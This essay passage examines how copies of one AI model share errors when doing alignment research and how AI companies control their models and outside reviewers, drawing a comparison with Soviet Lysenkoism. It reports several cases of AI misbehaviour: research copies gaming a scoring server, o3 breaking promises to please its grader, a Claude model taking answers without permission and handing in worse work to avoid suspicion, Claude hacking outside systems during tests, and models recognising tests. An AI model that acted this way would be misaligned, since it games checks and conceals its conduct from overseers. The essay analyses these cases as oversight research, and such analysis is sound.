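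Polanyi defended the discipline of a common opinion because without it cranks would fill the journals and take the money. The arithmetic supports this concern too, since 20 independent funders are just as likely to back a worthless project as a good one if each funder has a 10% chance of approving either. Together they will waste more on bad ideas than one strict funder would, but none of them can stop the others from paying for a test.

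## Shared errors when copies of one model do research, 2024 to 2026

AI companies now give part of their own research to AI models, and they often run many copies of one model at once. The copies have identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. They therefore have much more in common than human experts who learned from the same textbook, so their errors are likely to overlap more.

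According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the company's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

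### Nine copies of Claude

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one of the field's open problems, how a weak model can train a stronger one. The problem models a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

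The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. If the weak teacher's accuracy is *W*, the trained student's is *S*, and the student would reach *C* with perfectly correct labels, the score is

(*S* − *W*) ÷ (*C* − *W*)

With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, a student that reaches 75% scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

Two researchers first spent seven days adjusting four published methods, and their best score on a set of chat responses was 0.23. The nine copies then worked for five days, each with its own isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and access to a server that scored its results. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Because the copies could build on the researchers' methods and had far more working time, the result is better evidence of how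 much research costs than of how skilled the copies were.

The team gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting prompt. One suggested using tools for looking inside models, and another suggested giving some training examples more weight. Without these prompts, the copies soon settled on similar ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their full account of the experiment, and found that undirected copies concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The undirected copies still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers had.

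The forum may have encouraged this crowding, because a copy that reads about a promising result is likely to follow it up. But Claude also favoured a few families of ideas when the team had it write a large pool in advance, which suggests much of the crowding came from the model itself.

The findings carried over only in part. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. The team also tried a method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls the method used in that trial the copies' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the team may never have tested the best method at that scale.

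Some copies raised their scores by cheating. One changed the predicted label of a single test example, resubmitted, and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Another noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks and disqualified the ones they found.

### Ten alignment failures

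In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to retrain a small model so that it misbehaved less. Five copies worked on each of ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The copies could see their scores on three to five tests of each failure. The human researchers kept one more test hidden, and the top method beat the untrained model on that test for all ten failures.

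For comparison, 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety, had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the copies' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical chance error of 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

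The copies converged here too. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure, which a human team might also have followed. The methods worked on the hidden tests, but if the favoured method had a flaw that the tests missed, nearly every proposal would have contained it.

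Claude Opus 4.8 also did much of the checking. It approved the copies' code before training and afterwards reviewed their records for cheating, which it confirmed in 39 of 1,601 cases. Those 39 include only what the model recognized as cheating, and the model might overlook the same things as the copies it was checking. The hidden tests provided better protection because the operating system prevented the copies from accessing the test data.

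Chen and colleagues also had one Claude model train another. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

### How shared errors could mislead a safety assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, ask what happens if each generation of AI agents does the research that decides whether the next is safe to release. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Their argument runs as follows:

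1. Before releasing a model, its developers need to estimate the probability that it is "scheming", or secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. They cannot measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the model where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.
3. Human judgement on such questions is itself systematically flawed. Most physicists in the nineteenth century, for instance, believed that light travelled through an invisible ether.
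4. Agents learn partly from human approval, so training tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they miss.
5. The agents share weights, training data and methods, so their remaining errors are likely to coincide. Anyone who adds up their findings as if they were independent will be overconfident.
6. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here the first clear sign could be the release of a dangerous model.

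To illustrate the fifth step, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rest on the same unproven assumption. Some invented numbers show how much sharing an assumption matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. A harmless model always passes each paper's test. A scheming model passes half the time if the paper's assumption is right, and always passes if it is wrong.

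A scheming model then passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. If the ten papers rest on unrelated assumptions, it passes all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, and ten passes reduce the chance of scheming from 50% to about 0.25%. But if all ten share one assumption, it passes all ten with probability 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the chance of scheming is still about 9% after ten passes. A hundred more papers on the same assumption would barely reduce it. Each paper on its own is equally good evidence in both cases, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would not see the difference.

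The August experiments contain a real, less dramatic example. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, including how well it followed instructions on 200 fixed prompts. All ten winning models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but every method passed because the check could detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no real effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be 1 in 1,024. But the ten runs used only five base models, so a lucky score for one untrained model could produce two or three of the falls. For five independent results, the chance would be 1 in 32. The damage is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than ten independent results would provide.

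The fourth step of the argument is the hardest to assess. Training on human approval plausibly selects for errors that people miss, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often this happens in research. They also say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. The fifth step is easier to test, at least for short questions.

### Measuring the overlap

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on questions with three wrong options, where random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In an earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000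 questions wrong. On one of these, they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine, though a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result.

The formula for the effective number of judges needs the correlation between errors across questions, so the 60% cannot be used in it. Suppose 90% of people who get a question wrong choose the same tempting answer. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong will choose the same answer at least 81% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares agreement with how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. The 60% also leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, where a second opinion helps.

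Kim and colleagues do report a suitable correlation between models' errors for another task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. It was about 0.65 for typical models from different companies, which would make 20 models equivalent to 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65), or about 1.5, independent judges. The 0.65 figure may overstate the overlap, because the study measured errors against human ratings, so a mistaken human rating counts as an error for every model.

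Two models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this chance agreement in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a study of 130 models, and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers. Their measure also differs from the correlation in the formula.

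Goel and colleagues also found that models marking other models' work favour those that make similar mistakes. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen series marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of the answers from a larger Meta model. Meta's model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. A copy that reviews another copy's research is likely to be at least as lenient.

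Three studies from 2026 report correlations that do fit the formula:

- Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models, which had to estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.
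- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping.

| Study | Judges | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, copies of one model | 30 | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, different models | 30 | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Other tests of repeated answers from one model agree with the first row. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models stood in for individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, so further runs could not remove its errors.

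A majority vote among copies can be less accurate than a single copy. If each of 101 copies has a 60% chance of getting a question right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a misleading question lowers each copy's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, no number of copies can make voting reliable on questions that a typical copy is more likely to get wrong than right.

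People share errors too. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 judges on the same tasks, about twice the figure for the models. But this comparison favours people, because the majority human view defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made was scored as correct.

All these figures come from short questions, whereas in research an experiment can correct a wrong guess. They show that a vote among copies is weak evidence for an answer, but they do not measure how likely a research project is to reach a false conclusion.

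### Varied prompts, other models and objective checks

One remedy is to give the copies different instructions, as Anthropic did. This helped the copies find ideas in April, but in August Chen and colleagues gave five copies different directions written by human researchers and saw no improvement. Varied prompts have done little for judging answers. A prompt can send a copy to look somewhere new, but it does not give the copy different knowledge for judging what it finds. When Kohli reworded the question and reversed the order of the labels, the nine models still counted as about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. In competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning a different strategy to each attempt failed to fix the shared errors.

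Discussion among the copies does not help much either. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, answers within a team varied 93% less after three rounds of debate, but the team's shared error on each question was almost unchanged. An observer might mistake the growing consensus for progress.

Models from other companies are a better source of second opinions, though their errors also overlap. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together were right 84% of the time, while the best of them alone was right 90.5% of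 the time.

Choosing models for their differences helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes. But in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones raised a measure of diversity by 25 to 56% and slightly improved accuracy.

Human reviewers could add more independence. Adding one equally accurate person with unrelated errors to 30 copies would raise the number of effective judges from 1.1 to 2.1. But if training has left mainly the errors that people miss, as Bowkis and colleagues argue in their fourth step, the reviewer's errors are related to the copies' errors.

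The most convincing reply is to choose tasks with an objective check. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote was right on only 84%. If an outside check could recognize a correct answer, as a test of running code often can, the group could use its best attempt instead of its average opinion. The copies in April reached a score of 0.97 this way, after many failed ideas. Chen and colleagues make this case for their own tasks, where tests decided whether a method worked.

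But a check covers only what it measures. The copies in April found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned to a single test did not generalize. They also point out that automated researchers have no target when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Deciding whether tests are good enough still takes judgement, and copies of one model may all misjudge them in the same way.

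### Error without fear

Copies of one model can share errors without being coerced. Nobody threatened the copies that converged on self-training, and the models in Kohli's panel gained nothing by agreeing. They resemble Soviet graduates who sincerely repeated what they had learned from Feiginson's textbook. But shared error was only part of the Soviet case, because the government also punished people for correct answers. The counterpart in AI research would be a company that controls what its models say.

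Many of the geneticists who recanted in 1948 still knew that peas segregate 3:1, and they could say so again once it was safe. When copies of one model share an honest mistake, there is no concealed correct answer to recover, so someone else has to discover it. The repair could then be quick. A developer with no reason to defend the mistake can retrain one model and replace every copy, whereas Soviet biology had to wait for a new generation of teachers.

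## When the researchers and their reviewers answer to one company, 2025 to 2026

A company that develops an AI model controls it more fully than the Soviet state ever controlled a biologist. It trains the model, chooses its tasks, reads its work and can replace it overnight. The comparison with Lysenkoism is only an analogy, because a company is not a state and there is no well-documented case of one forcing a false scientific doctrine on its research models. We can test the analogy by asking who controls each of the five means of correction, and what models do when a truthful answer conflicts with the wishes of whoever grades or owns them.

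### Powers that no ruler had

After the August session of 1948, Soviet officials had to remove geneticists one at a time, and they could not change the beliefs of those who recanted. An AI company can retrain its model and replace every copy at once.

Retraining an AI model can take surprisingly little work compared with the years of lectures it took to teach false beliefs to Soviet students from Feiginson's textbook. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave a model false beliefs. For each belief, they had another model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and office memos, set in a world where the belief was true, and then trained the first model on them. One of the beliefs was that OpenAI's leaders insisted on a particular way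 of writing loops in code. The beliefs did not always come up when the model was working, but they often changed what it did.

A company also decides which results become public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, Model 2, which it did not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time, and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Outsiders cannot buy access to such a model to test it themselves.

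### Siding with the grader

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do the task well, or to work out what the grader rewards. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell which the model has learned.

Højmark and colleagues tested how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader wants, much as a ruler might test his yes-men by letting two groups believe he expected different results. One copy of the model learned from the invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task above all else, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The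 team ran the test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same course of training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With about 300 runs in each condition, the typical chance error in either gap is less than 4 points. Swapping the documents roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise. It multiplied those odds by about 68 for the late version, which was following the grader against the company's leaders.

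The team first told models about one authority at a time, but the results were ambiguous. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leaders would endorse the law, and adopted the style. The team removed this ambiguity by writing documents that described two authorities with opposite wishes. It also checked the method on three models that it had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

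Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over both users and leaders as training went on. Its choices between the other authorities changed much less, so training had made it more responsive to its grader without making it more responsive to its owner.

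That is a problem for the owner too. Stalin wanted grain, but Lysenko's evidence came from forms that farms had reason to fill in favourably. If a grader rewards research that looks convincing, a company could likewise get results that score well and mislead its own executives.

The figures may not carry over directly to models in public use, because the versions of o3 had received no safety training and neither kind of test required the model to report a scientific finding. The documents may also have favoured the grader in a way the team did not notice. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than it had before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

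Newer models may also recognize the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 once treated the conflict between the grader and the users as a trap and wrote the code the way the users wanted. A low score could therefore mean either that a model serves its users or that it produced what it predicted the testers hoped to see.

### Grok's searches for Elon Musk

Another company's model did defer to its owner. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reports that this surprised some experts. The programmer Simon Willison bought an account to check. When he asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject (Willison, *Grok*,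 2025).

Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk, according to The Decoder (2025). xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reprinted, was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". If that is right, nobody had to order Grok to follow Musk. The yes-man in Prendergast's model needs to find out what his boss thinks, and Grok could do this by searching because Musk publishes his opinions many times a day.

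By 15 July xAI had rewritten part of Grok's standing instructions to stop the searches, but it could as easily have changed them to make Grok follow Musk more closely.

This evidence is much weaker than the experiment on o3. It consists of a few users' reports about political opinions, without a count of how often the searches happened. These users could also see the searches. A model that had picked up its owner's opinions in training could repeat them without searching, so users would have no search to notice.

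### Rules that tell a model to refuse

Some companies publish rules about when a model should disagree. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, quotes a passage in which Anthropic writes that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic adds that "this is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

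According to the text Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude must also be open about it when it refuses. It may withhold its reasons, but it must not hand in deliberately poor work while implying that it has done its best.

The constitution allows Claude to object but not to resist. Its highest priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's decisions to retrain it or shut it down. This is sensible, because nobody can yet be sure that a model's values are sound. But it also means that a company tired of a model's objections could train them out of the next version. Soviet officials had no such power over Rapoport's objections to Lysenko, though they could keep him out of science.

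Models do not always obey such rules. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's own account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The constitution forbids this kind of concealment. The rule about illegitimate power is harder to test, because the model would have to believe that a wrongful request from Anthropic was real.

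Claude has criticized Anthropic in at least one published case. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. Before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The Next Web reported that Claude spent 24 minutes on the review and began by pointing out its own conflict of interest.

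Claude called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents completely from the public version, when it could have described the incident less specifically. Anthropic printed the criticisms and called them fair, but did not add the incident.

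A Soviet institute would hardly have printed such a review in 1949. But Anthropic commissioned this one, chose the question and decided whether to publish the answer. A single review also cannot show how often the model would criticize its maker. Anthropic could show this by running the same review several hundred times and publishing every result. Without all the results, readers can't tell whether the published review is typical, just as an official who saw only the vernalization forms that farms sent back couldn't tell how the other farms had done.

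### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In May 2026 it judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR 2026).

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

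The reviewers had read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made only small changes after hearing its comments. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, so they could spot a weak argument in it but had little chance of noticing a fact its drafters had missed.

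METR helped expose one such fact by asking for records. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so the search may have missed anything that Claude tends to overlook.

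### A factor of two

The most serious redactions concerned a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company has a stake in the answer because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) classes a model as "highly capable" if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If the public report on such a model is also heavily redacted, Anthropic must get an outside review. Anthropic itself decides whether the model is highly capable and whether the report is heavily redacted.

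In August the public report put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gave a central estimate just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

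METR also made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Using scores on one index of capabilities, METR calculated 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

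With so much uncertainty, "below two" and "about two" are both defensible, but readers of the public report could not see how close the decision had been.

They could not check METR's answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, especially for anyone who thinks the race is already too fast, but it applies to much of what an outsider would need to judge the company's progress. METR did have the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Lysenko's audience in August 1948 got no such warning when he announced the Central Committee's approval.

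Heavy redaction is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an earlier METR study of AI agents inside the companies, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that they withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

Critics disagree about whether this is an independent check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers and cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything.

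Jurkovic and colleagues began their work under older terms, and later reviews should get better terms. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes an arrangement announced on 15 October that gives six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. This answers part of Gyges's objection, though Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

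Cotra (2026), who worked on one of METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders otherwise have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators and notice if a company has picked a friendly one. METR's November assessment fell short of this standard, because METR told the public much less than it had learned.

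### The five means of correction in a company

| Means of correction | What exists | Who controls it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests against nature | Experiments, hidden tests and records of what models have done | The company, except for tests of public models | Models recognize tests, or nobody keeps the records |
| Open criticism | Public statements by staff and outsiders, and objections from models | People speak for themselves, but the company trains the models | Training removes the objections |
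| Posts and funds not controlled by one body | Rival companies, universities and non-profits | Many bodies for people, one company for all copies of its model | Copies replace the people who could have left |
| Contact with outside science | Papers, risk reports and outside reviews | The company decides what to share | Commercial secrecy grows |
| Truthful reports to those in power | Internal risk reports and anonymous complaints | Executives approve the risk reports | Executives reward reassuring answers |

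A company's safety records can fail by accident. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have revealed the problem. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic published the failure and corrected its February risk rating, whereas Lysenko never corrected his claims about vernalization.

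People at AI companies have much more freedom to object than Soviet biologists had. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction, and that the announcement drew wide public attention. Another Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

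Copies of a model cannot resign or take their knowledge to a rival, as human researchers can. Claude already writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products. As models take over more of the research, fewer people will know about a problem and be able to leave and talk about it, so the company could lose the protection that departing staff provide even if it silences no one.

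Anthropic has promised that at least 200 employees will receive its complete risk reports, that staff can report violations anonymously, and that it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. But the policy containing these promises is voluntary. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but the policy gives limited protection against a company that can change it so easily.

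### How a company differs from the Soviet state

Companies also have to answer to others, and their critics can complain and receive a polite reply, which no Soviet biologist could have expected from Stalin in 1949. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, but later retreated from this explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange about it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, had included the letter in a list of complaints, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. He called strong antibodies against corporate power "a healthy feature of a free society".

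Courts and rivals add to this pressure. Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator in October 2026, and investors can sue a company whose filings mislead them. A rival's researchers can publish evidence against a company's models, or build better ones using a method the company has rejected. Rivals are less useful for checking safety, because each has a commercial reason to prefer a low estimate of risk. Cotra adds that companies find it hard to share safety methods privately, and that their public reports usually lack the detail others would need to copy the methods.

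A company's interest in the truth also depends on the question. It finds out quickly if its models write code that does not run, as Stalin would have if a bomb had not exploded. It gets no such feedback on an estimate of catastrophic risk, and a high estimate could delay a product. On that question the company is closer to Stalin's position with the branched wheat, because it has already committed itself to one answer. According to Claude's review, Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. That suggests real debate, though outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic published the review.

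Researchers can repeat a test on a model as often as they like, which is the greatest advantage over the Soviet case. Nobody could have asked Zhukovsky about heredity again in a world where Stalin favoured genetics, but Højmark and colleagues did something similar with o3. Repetition also exposes rare behaviour. If a model slanted one report in 200 towards its owner's view, 100 independent tests would have about a 61% chance of missing it, while 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance.

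This only works for people who have access to the model. Anyone can repeat the part of Højmark and colleagues' study that used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but testing o3 required OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI cooperated, and some of its researchers co-authored the study even though the result was unflattering. The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in actual use, but a model that recognizes the test could pass all 1,000.
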